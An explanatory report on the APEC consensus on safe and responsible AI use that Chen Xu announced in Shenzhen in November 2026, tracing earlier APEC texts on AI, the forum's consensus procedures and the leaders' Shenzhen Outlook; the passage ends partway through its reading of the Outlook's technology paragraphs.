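# The APEC consensus on safe AI use announced in Shenzhen in November 2026

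## What Chen Xu announced, and what kind of body APEC is

On 17 November 2026 the Chinese diplomat Chen Xu told a press conference in Shenzhen that the members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) had reached an important consensus on artificial intelligence. APEC is a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, including the United States, China, Japan and Russia. It was founded in 1989, and its commitments are voluntary. Its leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) records that they adopted a document called the Shenzhen Outlook on 19 November. Chen spoke before that document was final, and he gave no details of what the members had agreed.

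### The press conference

Chen chaired the Senior Officials' Meeting, which prepares texts for APEC's ministers and leaders. He had held the post since at least December 2025, when SUFE's *China Unveils APEC 2026 Theme and Priorities in Shenzhen* (2025), an APEC news text that a Shanghai university reposted, named him as chair. Until 2025 he had been China's ambassador to the United Nations. He spoke both as chair of a negotiation among 21 members and as an official of the host government, and neither role allowed him to commit the other 20 members.

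Most English-language readers got the news from Reuters. In the agency's report, which AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) carried, Chen made three statements:

- Members had held an in-depth discussion and reached an important consensus on AI-related issues.
- Their discussions had included "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI".
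- They had discussed, for the first time, the role of data in driving AI growth.

Reuters directly quotes only the statement about safe deployment and paraphrases the consensus and the remark about data. The quoted sentence refers to "in-depth discussions on a wide range of issues" and doesn't mention any agreement. A reader with only the Reuters report would know that members had agreed on something about AI and had discussed safety, but not whether they had agreed about safety.

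Chinese reports of the same briefing fill part of that gap. The fullest account of Chen's opening remarks is 央视新闻's *APEC“中国年”一系列会议和活动取得丰硕成果* (2026), published that morning by CCTV News, the state broadcaster's news service. It is a paraphrase, but the reporter slips into "we" at one point, so it probably follows his prepared remarks closely. In this account, the parties reached a series of important consensuses on three subjects: the use of digital and intelligent technology for economic growth, digital connectivity, and the safe deployment and responsible application of AI. Pan Yichun gives the same list in a longer Beijing News report, *APEC观察｜事关人工智能、互联互通，APEC吹风会释放最新信号* (潘, 2026), and writes that the parties discussed these subjects in depth and reached important consensus on them. Reuters's quotation has an ellipsis just before the words on safe deployment, which very likely replaced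 the words on growth and connectivity.

So Chen does seem to have claimed agreement on safe deployment, along with two other things. How much he claimed depends partly on the Chinese word *gongshi* (共识), which can mean a formal consensus on a text or any shared understanding that comes out of a meeting. Officials often use it in the plural, as in "a series of" *gongshi*. Four days earlier, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had described the year's meetings in similar terms. In Xinhua's English version, *China expects greater consensus, more tangible outcomes with APEC parties* (2026), participants reach "a number of common understandings on cooperation". That is probably a better guide to Chen's meaning than the English phrase "an important consensus", which suggests a single agreement with definite content.

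CCTV News lists the AI consensus among the results of the year's ministerial meetings and of APEC Digital Week, a series of events in the city of Chengdu in July. 中华网's *APEC高官会主席用一句俗语谈AI合作 共寻共识谋发展* (2026), which reposts an article by China Review News, reports that more than 20 officials of ministerial rank and nearly a thousand representatives of government, business, universities and research institutes attended the Chengdu events. According to the article, they reached "many important consensuses" on connectivity, skills, an open-source digital ecosystem and the safe development of AI. Professors and company executives cannot commit an economy to anything, so a consensus among all these people would be a loose one. But the Chengdu events also produced written statements, including one from the High-Level Forum on AI on 24 July, in which APEC (2026) put its points under headings that include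 safe development and deployment, and responsible adoption. Chen's phrase is very close to a combination of those two headings, so in November he was probably describing what members had already accepted in July.

His remark about data lost more in the English translation. Reuters reported that members discussed the role of data "in driving AI growth", but according to both CCTV News and Pan's report, they discussed how data can promote growth, which in an economic forum means economic growth. China had planned to discuss this since at least May, when City News Service's *APEC Shanghai Meeting Shifts Focus to AI, Energy Security, And Supply Chain* (2026) listed "data-driven growth" among the policy dialogues that China would hold after Digital Week opened. In *聚焦APEC丨新华社经济随笔：切身感受APEC最扎实的共识、热度最高的合作*, Xinhua reporters Hu Linguo and Tang Shining (胡 and 唐, 2026) write that a high-level roundtable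 in July was the first to treat data as a separate subject of policy dialogue within APEC, and that it shifted the discussion from managing data well to using it well. These discussions of data did not concern the safety of AI systems.

Later coverage shortened the story. By the evening of 17 November, CCTV had published a video item, 央视新闻's *视频丨首次聚焦数据赋能增长议题 APEC“中国年”取得丰硕成果* (2026), whose text said that members had reached consensus on the "safe and compliant" application of AI. It left out growth and connectivity and replaced "responsible" with "compliant", which implies rules to comply with, though Chen had not mentioned any. Two days later, the technology site The Next Web combined Reuters's first two statements in the headline of Stan (2026), *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*. The article itself is more careful, reporting the consensus and the talks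 on safe deployment in separate sentences and noting that Chen gave no details. It appeared at 4:27 pm Shenzhen time, about five hours before Xinhua reported that the leaders had adopted their text, so a hurried reader could easily have mistaken the headline for news of the summit's result.

The same briefing also led to a headline with nearly the opposite meaning. *陳旭：人工智能須共同研究凝聚共識* (陳, 2026), roughly "Chen Xu: AI needs joint study to build consensus", ran in the Hong Kong outlet Metro HK and is based on an answer Chen gave later in the session. An American reporter had asked about technological competition between the United States and China, a day after Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Chen replied that AI should benefit all of humanity. *APEC深圳峰會成果文件磋商啟動 中方強調AI應普惠全人類* (星島日報, 2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao, quotes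 him as saying that it should not belong exclusively to one group or one country. According to Pan, he added that the parties therefore need to study and discuss AI together before a broad international consensus can form.

Within one morning, Chen announced a consensus on AI and described another as still to be built. The two remarks are compatible if the first meant the Chengdu understandings and the second something wider. He more or less made that distinction himself when he said that China would build on existing consensus and results to obtain practical outcomes on AI from the leaders' meeting. In the version that 中华网 carries, he added that progress would come provided that all sides moved towards each other and took account of each other's concerns. That condition suggests that the negotiated text was not yet finished.

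Also on 17 November, Xinhua's *Consultations underway on APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting outcome documents* (2026) reported Chen as saying that members were still consulting on what the leaders would adopt. He therefore cannot have been referring to the leaders' wording when he spoke of a consensus on AI.

### Economies, not countries

APEC's 21 members produce about 60 percent of the world's output, according to City News Service. They are Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Peru, the Philippines, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Chinese Taipei, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, are both members. India and the European Union countries are not, so even a firm APEC agreement on AI would leave out the bloc with the most extensive AI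 law.

Reuters called APEC's members "countries", but APEC calls them "economies". Taiwan is a member under the name Chinese Taipei, and Hong Kong, which was still a British colony when it joined, has its own seat. The term "economies" allowed both to join in 1991 along with the People's Republic of China, without anyone having to decide which of the three were states. For the same reason, the annual summit is called the Economic Leaders' Meeting, and Taiwan sends an envoy instead of its president. The summit's Chinese name also includes the word "informal".

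The word also fits what the forum does. APEC exists to promote trade, investment and growth, and it tends to discuss AI in terms of productivity, skills and commerce. An arms control conference would start with the dangers of AI.

One member hosts APEC each year and gains influence by choosing the theme and priorities, convening the meetings and providing the chair of the Senior Officials' Meeting. China hosted in 2026 for the third time, after 2001 and 2014. It chose "Building an Asia-Pacific Community to Prosper Together" as its theme and openness, innovation and cooperation as its priorities. When China presented them in December 2025, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu singled out AI under innovation. According to SUFE, he called for standards that work together across borders and for an equitable sharing of the benefits. The host can also draft proposals before other members do. City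 News Service reported that by May China had circulated concept papers for a new plan on transport and trade links and intended to introduce a regional roadmap for AI and the digital economy.

The host cannot adopt anything alone, and it has an interest in the year looking like a success. China Daily's *APEC meeting sees consensus on cooperation* (2026) reports a similar briefing that Chen gave in August, after a meeting in Dalian, on corruption, oceans and fisheries, food security, health and energy. On 17 November he again reported good results on every subject he covered, which included trade, finance, tourism, forests and small businesses as well as AI. A chair is expected to announce consensus on the eve of a summit, so the announcement is evidence that members had some common ground, but rather poor evidence of how much.

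### How a text climbs to the leaders

Most APEC texts start far below the leaders. The lowest level consists of working groups of specialists. The main ones for AI are the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group. The July forum in Chengdu tasked the Steering Group with holding further policy dialogues on AI.

The senior officials rank above the working groups. They are usually diplomats or trade officials, and each economy sends one delegation. In the Chinese year they met informally in Shenzhen in December 2025, then held full meetings in Guangzhou in February, Shanghai in May and Dalian in August, and a last one in Shenzhen that ended just before Chen's press conference. Chen described the senior officials' meeting as an important channel for preparing what the leaders would adopt. The purpose of the meetings changes over the year. In Shanghai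 the officials reviewed draft blueprints for a regional free trade area and for digital growth. China Daily's *Dalian meeting further boosts APEC cooperation* (2026) reports that delegates in Dalian called for stronger cooperation on AI while preparations for the November summit intensified. After the Dalian meeting, Chen said that those preparations were entering a new stage.

Ministers meet in parallel, each group on its own subject. CCTV News counts ten such meetings in 2026, from women's affairs to finance, and lists the Digital Week in Chengdu alongside them. The digital and AI ministers met during that week and issued their own statement. The leaders, at the top, meet once a year for two days and mostly adopt what officials have already negotiated.

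APEC ministers can issue a statement that the leaders never take up, and a forum of experts and officials can issue a text that no minister has negotiated. "APEC members agreed" can therefore describe texts of very different standing. In his reported sentence on AI, Chen did not specify the level at which members had agreed.

### Agreement without a vote

APEC decides by consensus, which in practice means that a text passes when no member maintains an objection. In rough outline, the host or another sponsor circulates a draft, and delegations send it home, where ministries check it for anything that conflicts with national policy or that a rival might later quote against them. The delegations return with comments, and the disputed passages go into square brackets, which officials then work through one at a time.

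Any member can hold up a passage, and an objection from Brunei formally counts as much as one from the United States. If an objection persists, the drafters can weaken the verb, so that members "encourage" something instead of undertaking to do it. They can also add a qualifier such as "as appropriate", return to language that leaders accepted in an earlier year, which is hard for anyone to refuse, or delete the passage. When the brackets have gone, the chair asks whether anyone still objects, and if no one does, the text is adopted. Nobody votes, so there is no record of which members supported the text and which merely accepted it.

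Chen said that on trade, members were looking for the "greatest common divisor". The phrase describes this process accurately, because the greatest common divisor of several numbers is never larger than the smallest of them and is often much smaller. An APEC text contains only what the least willing of the 21 members can accept on each point. Because one refusal is enough to keep a measure out, its absence is little evidence of how many members wanted it.

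Such different governments can reach this kind of consensus largely because APEC's commitments are voluntary and not legally binding. Each economy decides whether to act on them, how, and how fast. An APEC declaration is not a treaty. No parliament ratifies it, no court can hear a complaint under it, and a member that ignores it faces no penalty beyond some embarrassment at the next meeting. In the World Trade Organization, by contrast, a member can bring a formal case against another and may win permission to retaliate.

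The July statement from the AI forum in Chengdu is typical of the resulting prose. The Chinese version that APEC issued uses the verb for "encourage" seven times in about a page, and in one place members encourage each other to "consider" adopting certain AI policies. An economy could follow that wording by considering such a policy and then rejecting it.

Some delegates regard this looseness as the forum's strength. At the Shanghai meeting in May, Felipe Henriquez of Chile told City News Service that APEC mattered "because it is based on dialogue", at a time when countries lack trust in one another. The argument has some merit, since governments that would never sign a treaty together may still accept a common statement, which gives their officials a reason to meet again.

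APEC members can fail to agree even when the stakes are low. The summit in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, on 17 and 18 November 2018 ended without a leaders' declaration for the first time since the annual leaders' meetings began in 1993. The United States and China were in the middle of a tariff war. The United States wanted firm language against unfair trade practices, meaning China's, while China wanted the text to condemn protectionism and unilateralism, meaning American tariffs. Reform of the World Trade Organization was another point of disagreement. The usual remedies failed because each government saw the other's preferred words as an accusation and would not accept a text without some version of its own. Papua New Guinea's prime minister, Peter O'Neill, who chaired the summit, blamed the impasse on "the two big giants in the room". He later issued a chairman's statement, which a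 host publishes when there is no consensus to report and which carries only the host's authority.

The disputed wording in Port Moresby would have bound no one. Governments fought over it because a leaders' declaration is a public record of what they have accepted, and they expect others to quote it back at them. Failure on that scale is rare. Hairsine (2025), in *APEC summit adopts declarations on AI and demographic change*, reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the summit before Shenzhen, in the South Korean city of Gyeongju, closed with a joint declaration. But consultations on the leaders' documents for Shenzhen were still under way when Chen spoke to reporters, eight years to the day after the Port Moresby summit opened, and either of the same two governments could still have blocked the documents.

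## What APEC members had already agreed about AI

APEC members already shared a good deal of wording on AI before their leaders met in Shenzhen. Between August 2025 and July 2026, their leaders, digital ministers and trade ministers, as well as a forum of officials and outside experts, all issued texts that addressed it.

The texts differ mainly in who adopted them and in how strong their verbs are. APEC has no official scale of verbs, but its drafters follow a common diplomatic convention. Governments that "note" or "recognize" something accept only that it exists or matters. When they "welcome" or "commend" it, they approve of it without taking on a task. "Call for" is a little stronger than APEC's usual "encourage". The strongest forms are "we will" and "we commit", which governments use to state what they will do themselves. The strength of a commitment also depends on what is promised,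 since agreeing to hold another meeting requires very little of a government.

### The AI Initiative of 2025

The main text is the APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative (2026-2030), which members developed in 2025 under the leadership of South Korea, that year's host. The digital and AI ministers had met in the Korean city of Incheon in early August. In APEC's *2025 Digital and AI Ministerial Statement* (2025), they commended the work under way on an AI initiative due by the end of the year and supported further work on "trust, safety, fairness and confidence" in the use of digital technologies such as AI.

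The leaders adopted the Initiative in Gyeongju, where they met on 31 October and 1 November 2025. In its archive of meeting documents, APEC (2025) files it as a leaders' text in its own right, separate from the declaration of the same summit, so it has the highest standing that an APEC text can have. In the version on APEC's website, the leaders set out three objectives:

- resilient economic growth, through AI innovation and "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems"
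- wider participation in the AI economy, through cooperation and capacity building (training, advice and shared experience that help members carry out a policy)
- more development and adoption of AI, with the help of efficient energy technology and investment in infrastructure

The leaders chose three goals to pursue these objectives, with twelve actions in total. The first is "successful AI transformation", under which economies review their own readiness for AI, exchange policies, and explore cross-border partnerships between governments and companies. The second is to build skills among civil servants, businesses, workers and consumers. The third is to invest in data centres, cloud computing, power sources and electricity grids.

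None of the twelve actions requires an economy to change a law. Four begin with "encourage", and most of the others with verbs such as "promote", "share", "support" or "facilitate". The readiness reviews are voluntary. The action closest to an instruction is for economies to "take appropriate measures" to upgrade their digital infrastructure as demand for data grows, and each economy decides which measures are appropriate. The leaders also acknowledged that members take different approaches to AI policy.

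The Initiative mentions only one new institution, an Asia-Pacific AI Center that South Korea will fund and operate by itself. The leaders "acknowledge" South Korea's decision to set it up, which means the other 20 members accepted the centre but took on none of its cost.

Under the Initiative, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group are to review progress at their joint meeting each year, beginning in 2026, and hold a final review in 2030. The Steering Group then includes the results in its annual report to the senior officials. The leaders set no targets or figures, so the reviewers have little to measure progress against. The only content the leaders specifically requested for the reviews is information about members' activities.

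Safety is almost absent from the Initiative, which does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". In Incheon, the ministers had named five qualities that people need from digital technology: "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability". The leaders called for continued efforts on the last four but left out safety, without giving a reason.

APEC's *2025 Leaders' Gyeongju Declaration* (2025) introduces the Initiative in the fifteenth of its 25 paragraphs. The leaders recognize that AI could reshape economies worldwide, and endorse the Initiative as "a joint step" towards AI transformation. They repeat the call for secure, accessible, trustworthy and reliable AI, and encourage economies to "explore collaborative approaches" so that everyone can take part in the AI economy. The rest of the declaration treats AI as a useful tool in trade procedures, the creative industries,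 energy and health care. On trade, for example, the leaders encourage members to voluntarily share their experience of adopting AI.

According to Financial News' *‘Gyeongju Declaration’ Omits Multilateral Free Trade Language* (2025), the Gyeongju Declaration was the first APEC declaration to address the gap in AI between members, but it had no language on multilateral free trade. Members therefore found it easier in 2025 to agree on AI than on part of the subject they had founded the forum to discuss. Still, they agreed only on a limited version of AI cooperation. TechInformed reported that China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Gyeongju meeting, but neither of the leaders' texts mentions it.

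### Three texts from three days in Chengdu

The next three texts came from Digital Week in July 2026, one from each of three events held on consecutive days. A different Chinese agency led each event.

| Date | Event | Leading Chinese official | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting | Li Lecheng, Minister of Industry and Information Technology | Joint statement by the ministers |
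| 24 July | High-Level Forum on AI | Zhuang Rongwen, head of the Cyberspace Administration of China | Statement in the name of the member economies |
| 25 July | Data for Growth High-Level Roundtable | Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration | Statement by the chair |

The first two are easy to confuse. The ministers' text has "Chengdu Statement" in its official title, but the forum's text also came from Chengdu, a day later, and deals more directly with AI. Both contain the same sentence on open-source models. The names Chengdu Ministerial Statement and Chengdu Forum Statement distinguish them.

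The Chengdu Ministerial Statement has the clearer standing, because the ministers responsible for telecommunications and digital policy adopted it jointly. In a notice the same day, APEC (2026) described its contents as "the consensus outcomes of the ministers" in five areas: connectivity, economic growth, skills, a trusted digital environment, and investment and open source. Li also spoke of the consensus reached at the meeting, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). Officials were already using the word "consensus" in July, almost four months before Chen's press conference.

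APEC's *2026 Digital and AI Ministerial Statement* uses "encourage" 18 times in 18 paragraphs. The ministers encourage economies to bring affordable networks to remote areas, to speed up innovation and "the responsible adoption of digital technologies and AI", and to supply small firms with digital products that are cheap and easy to use. They want both policymakers and the public to learn more about AI. Members may share AI knowledge and technology, but only voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms".

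The ministers use firmer language in three places, none of them mainly about AI. They reaffirm a "continued commitment" to equip people with digital skills, say they "will" continue to cooperate on the flow of data, and express "deep concern" about online scams, which they consider a threat to people's savings and to trust in the digital economy. The only AI risk they list, alongside scams and data breaches, is "deliberate misuse". They call on members to promote innovation that addresses these risks, and encourage industry to "enhance accountability".

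The ministers encouraged economies to support open-source models and projects with "strong security assurance" during development and deployment. Developers publish open-source models so that others can run and modify them. This gives poorer economies access to technology they could not build themselves, but developers can't easily withdraw a model once it is public. The ministers did not define "security assurance" or say who should check it.

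Accounts of the meeting went further than the statement ministers adopted. APEC's *Ministers Seek Common Ground on AI’s Future in the Asia-Pacific* (2026) listed collaboration on standards among the "actions on the table". The adopted statement lists technical standards as one of seven topics on which economies might voluntarily share best practices. Xinhua reported Li as saying that the meeting had emphasised faster development of communication and computing infrastructure, but the statement doesn't mention computing infrastructure. Li may have been accurate, since he was describing the meeting and not only the text. Still, a chair's description of a consensus can go beyond the text that members accepted, even when that text is public.

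### The four areas of the forum statement

The Chengdu Forum Statement is shorter, and it is less clear who adopted it. APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) records that ministers, policymakers, company representatives and academics attended the forum, but the statement is in the name of "APEC member economies" and lists no signatories. Government delegations had presumably cleared the wording beforehand, since part of it matches the ministers' text exactly. In APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), the members "look forward to promoting cooperation" in four areas.

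The first area is secure development and deployment. The official Chinese version uses *anquan* (安全) here, which can mean either "secure" or "safe" and is very likely the source of "safe deployment" in Chen's remarks. The members encourage AI development that "prioritizes security" and innovation that addresses risks. They then encourage economies to exchange best practices on infrastructure. On data, they "will work to facilitate cross-border data flows", which they describe as critical to AI development, while strengthening the trust of consumers and businesses.

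The line on data is the firmest policy promise in the statement. Developers often want to train and run AI systems on data from several economies, but many governments, including China's, restrict the transfer of personal or sensitive data abroad. The words "will work to facilitate" commit members to some effort in favour of transfers but do not require any of them to lift a restriction. The line seems a little out of place under a heading about security, because freer movement of data helps companies build AI but does not by itself make the resulting systems secure.

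Under the heading of responsible adoption, the members encourage the use of AI throughout the economy, promote education and training "for all segments of our societies", and recognize the growing role of AI in trade and customs. The heading mentions responsibility, but the passage is almost entirely about adoption. The members do not mention testing a system before using it, or who should be responsible when it causes harm.

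The third area, an environment for innovation, contains the most political sentence, in which the members "commend" policies that promote "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches" to AI. They are approving of leaving much of the development of AI to companies and competition, without asking anyone to adopt such policies. They also encourage economies to consider policies that address risks and promote responsible adoption. The passage ends with the ministers' sentence on open-source models, including its opening condition that support for them should respect security, data protection and intellectual property rights.

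In *AI Cooperation Priorities Outlined for Asia-Pacific*, Chen and Cui (2026) summarised the statement for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. They left out its praise for market-oriented policies, although the official Chinese version includes it. They also wrote that the statement advised members to "adopt" balanced policies on risk, but members had only encouraged each other to "consider" such policies. They called the statement a roadmap and a "concrete framework", although it contains no deadlines or named projects.

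The last area is inclusive cooperation. The English heading refers to "broad-based cooperation" and the English text does not use the word "inclusive", but the Chinese heading has a phrase closer to "inclusive and shared". The members welcome capacity building and knowledge sharing, and "will continue support" for every APEC economy to take part in the AI economy. They do not mention money. Their only specific commitment is to hold the policy dialogues on AI in the Digital Economy Steering Group.

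According to APEC's account, participants at the forum called for greater transparency from AI developers and for "interoperable governance approaches", meaning national rules that differ but can work together. The members adopted neither proposal in their statement. China also announced at the forum that it would set up a centre for APEC cooperation on cross-border data flows, to work on policy research, regulatory alignment and industry services. Like the Korean AI centre, it is the host's own project, and the forum statement doesn't mention it.

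### What Shanghai and Dalian added

The officials' meetings before and after Digital Week produced more discussion than agreement. Officials met in Shanghai from 11 to 19 May, and APEC (2026) announced at the start that the Telecommunications and Information Working Group had "AI safety" on its agenda. That phrase is rare in APEC's material, and here it was an agenda item for specialists working well below ministerial level.

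The senior officials, who met on the last two days, discussed AI mainly as a source of growth. Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said China wanted a roadmap for AI and the digital economy that would support "innovation-driven growth", according to APEC's *Senior Officials Advance Trade, Connectivity and Innovation Agenda in Shanghai* (2026). A Singaporean delegate, Tan Khee Giap, suggested that China treat AI as a public good and create a platform to widen access to it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Delegates call for AI cooperation, trade resilience at APEC Senior Officials' Meeting* (2026). Xi had used very similar language in Gyeongju, where he asked for AI to be a "public good for the international community". The phrase does not appear in any of the texts that members adopted that summer.

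APEC's trade ministers did adopt a joint statement a few days later, in the nearby city of Suzhou. In the *2026 Ministers Responsible for Trade Joint Statement* (2026), they are "committed to harnessing AI's benefits for trade" and to expanding trade in AI-related goods and services. This is stronger than anything the digital ministers wrote about AI in July, but it covers only commerce. The trade ministers were more cautious about AI standards, welcoming "voluntary experience sharing" on those related to trade. They also encouraged economies to keep discussing trade rules as AI becomes more important. In *APEC Ministers Agree on Digital Trade, AI and Supply Chains*, written for the Chinese business publication Caixin, Lu described the outcome as a consensus that included AI cooperation, so Chen's announcement in November was at least the third of its kind that year.

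APEC's Sub-Committee on Standards and Conformance continued the discussion of standards in Dalian on 21 and 22 August. A technical standard sets out what a product must do or how people should test it. Conformity assessment means checking, by testing, inspection or certification, that a product meets the standard. When economies don't accept each other's checks, a company has to repeat them in every market. For instance, a manufacturer of medical scanners with AI software might have to pay for much the same tests several times.

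More than 70 delegates took part, according to China Daily's *APEC eyes need for standards to cover AI* (2026), and China had put AI on the agenda together with clean energy. The sub-committee's vice-chair, Byung Goo Kang, expected "a new type of regulation on AI" and wanted economies to exchange information on standards and on products containing AI. He said mutual recognition, in which economies accept each other's test reports and certificates, looks good on paper but faces many barriers in practice. Anton Shalaev, who heads Russia's standards agency, went further and wanted "very unified rules" for new technologies such as AI.

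Unified rules would go well beyond the Chengdu texts, in which members acknowledged that their approaches to AI policy differed. The Dalian delegates exchanged views, reviewed projects and reaffirmed the general value of standards for trade, but the newspaper reports no common AI standard and no agreement to recognise each other's AI tests. The discussion was largely about barriers to trade. A shared test could make AI products safer if it were demanding, but members had not yet chosen any test.

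Two side events in Dalian belong loosely to the follow-up to the AI Initiative. On 24 August the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), a regional body the leaders had named as a partner in the Initiative, ran a tabletop exercise and two panel discussions for about 40 people. PECC (2026) described the event to the senior officials as "a practical contribution" to the Initiative. Tsinghua CISS's *APEC Policy Dialogue on Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence for Innovative Growth* (2026) reports that China's senior APEC official, Cheng Lie, opened a policy dialogue on AI and growth on 25 August.

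The senior officials closed the Dalian meetings on 28 August. According to China Daily, Chen told reporters that they had discussed how AI could raise growth and narrow the digital divide, as well as data flows and the alignment of regulations. But a new leaders' text on AI was still only a Chinese proposal. In its account of the closing session, APEC (2026) listed "artificial intelligence and the digital economy" among the outcomes that China had "proposed".

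### What was settled, and what was new about data

The July texts cover all three subjects on which Chen announced consensus in November. His words on safe deployment and responsible application echo the forum statement, and the first two sections of the Chengdu Ministerial Statement cover connectivity and economic growth. Common AI standards, and whether the leaders would adopt a new AI text of their own, were still open at the end of August.

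On data, by contrast, CCTV News reported that Chen claimed only an in-depth discussion. The distinction is accurate, since the roundtable of 25 July produced only a chair's statement, as the Port Moresby summit had in 2018. A footnote in APEC's *Data for Growth High-level Roundtable Chair’s Statement* (2026) records that "varying views were also expressed during the meeting". It follows a sentence about making more data available, removing barriers to digital services and supporting the use of data, but does not identify the members who disagreed or their objections.

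APEC members had already agreed to much of the language on data in the chair's statement. In Incheon the ministers promised to "continue our cooperation on facilitating the flow of data", and the leaders repeated the line in Gyeongju. In Suzhou the trade ministers added "across borders" and references to data protection and privacy. On 24 July, the day before the chair's statement, the members also called data flows critical to AI development.

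The roundtable's focus on using data was new, though CCTV News' *APEC to Expand Cooperation in New Areas* (2026) claims only that these were the first high-level policy discussions under the theme "Data for Growth". The chair's statement covers access to data, its commercial use and the connection of separate data systems. APEC's *AI's Future Depends on the Accessibility of Data* (2026) gives weather records as one example from the roundtable. Combined with predictive AI models, they can help farmers protect crops and emergency services respond faster. Speakers wanted different national systems to work together securely, without identical rules. AI came up a good deal, as the title of the APEC account suggests, and this may explain the Reuters version of Chen's remark.

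APEC (2026) announced the result as a chair's statement that "encourages cooperation" on data, and did not call it a consensus. Members had therefore openly recorded their disagreement on the only part of Chen's announcement that was new in 2026.

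## From China's proposed AI text to what the leaders adopted

China wanted the leaders to adopt a new text on AI in Shenzhen. On 19 November they adopted the Shenzhen Outlook, which was the summit's main document, and a statement on technology and employment. Both relate to AI, but the term "AI" hardly appears in either.

### China's proposal

In Dalian, China proposed several "outcomes", APEC's term for what is usually a document that ministers or leaders can adopt. One was on AI and the digital economy. According to APEC's *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount* (2026), China also wanted an outcome on connectivity and a "standalone outcome" on the Free Trade Area of the Asia-Pacific, a long-discussed plan to bring all the members into one trade zone. Ma Zhaoxu asked the other delegations in Dalian to speed up their consultations.

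By 13 November, five days before the summit, China was calling the main document the Shenzhen declaration. Mao Ning said that day that China expected members to adopt it and to achieve more practical results in trade, connectivity, the digital economy and AI. EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders' Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026) reported her remarks in English, and *China erwartet Verabschiedung von Shenzhen-Erklärung von APEC-Staats- und -Regierungschefs* (2026), from the German service of China's state radio, used the same name, *Shenzhen-Erklärung*.

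APEC published an account of the senior officials' discussions on 16 November that still described the AI text as a Chinese proposal. According to EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026), the proposed text would encourage the use of AI in health care, education and energy. It would also call for safe and trusted development of AI and for action on digital divides, the gaps between people with good access to digital technology and people without it. The officials urged that people across the region share in the benefits.

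This short, second-hand summary gives the topics of the Chinese text but not the verbs, so it is unclear whether members would have committed to anything on safety or only encouraged it. The summary does show that China wanted to combine wider use of AI with some safeguards. The next morning, Chen spoke of safe deployment and responsible application, and his words fit this proposal about as well as they fit the Chengdu statements. If he had the proposal in mind, he was announcing a consensus on what APEC had described a day earlier as one member's idea.

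### The last days of negotiation

Carlos Kuriyama, who directs the Policy Support Unit, the research arm of APEC's secretariat, spoke to Reuters about the negotiation on 17 November. EconoTimes' *APEC Delegates Press for Summit Statement Amid U.S.-China Trade Strains* (2026) summarised the interview. Kuriyama said that the American delegation was working with other economies on shared wording and that delegations had not yet finalised the statement. He did not expect the new tensions between Washington and Beijing to derail it, and he hoped to have "good news" on Thursday 19 November.

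Kuriyama said that delegates had discussed safe and responsible uses of AI, including how it could support growth, employment and development. He named productivity and paperless customs procedures as practical areas for cooperation. The summary of China's proposal does not mention employment, but two days later the leaders adopted a technology text with employment in its title. The negotiators may therefore have been moving the AI discussion towards jobs by the time he spoke. However, Kuriyama worked for the secretariat, not a delegation, and did not describe any draft.

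The leaders adopted the documents on Thursday, as he had hoped. Xinhua released the English text of the Outlook at 9:50 that evening. It released the accompanying Technology Statement the following afternoon, though it gives Thursday as the adoption date for that text too. The statement's official title begins "APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies" and goes on to name employment and prosperity as the aims. The Outlook includes the Technology Statement's title, but anyone reading it on Thursday night probably could not have found the statement's text.

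Two more documents accompanied the Outlook, a Connectivity Blueprint and a Trade Digitalization Cooperation Framework for 2027 to 2030. *Shenzhen APEC*, a column in the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle (Singh, 2026), groups the three documents under trade, innovation and connectivity. Singh thinks it deserves credit that all 21 members took part and adopted a common text, but his headline describes the summit as a success for the host and "not breakthrough".

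That seems about right when the result is compared with China's list from August. China obtained its document on connectivity. The Outlook includes a paragraph on the Asia-Pacific free trade area, but the area has no document of its own. The separate trade document covers digital paperwork and online commerce. The leaders adopted no text with AI in its title, so the AI Initiative of 2025 is still the only APEC leaders' text devoted to AI.

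### Paragraphs 11 to 13 of the Outlook

The Outlook has four themed parts, on trade and investment, connectivity, innovation, and economic growth. The leaders deal with technology mainly under innovation, in paragraphs 11 to 13. In the third paragraph, they describe APEC as a forum with "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles" and an "incubator of ideas", and this description applies to all the promises that follow.

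Paragraph 11 is general. In APEC's (2026) English text, the leaders recognise that technology and innovation are "profoundly reshaping our economies", similar to what they said about AI in Gyeongju. They promise to use technological progress to raise productivity and improve the quality of life. They also support cooperation in science and technology to create a "competitive, resilient and secure innovation ecosystem", meaning the network of companies, universities, investors and public bodies that produces new technology. They want this network to be secure, which is different from wanting its products to be safe. The leaders also encourage members to exchange good practices voluntarily.

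In paragraph 12, on the digital economy, the leaders encourage economies to extend digital connections, strengthen infrastructure, teach digital skills and develop digital platforms. They also want economies to narrow digital divides between social groups and between towns and the countryside. They do not mention the gap between richer and poorer members, which was a theme of the Gyeongju Declaration.

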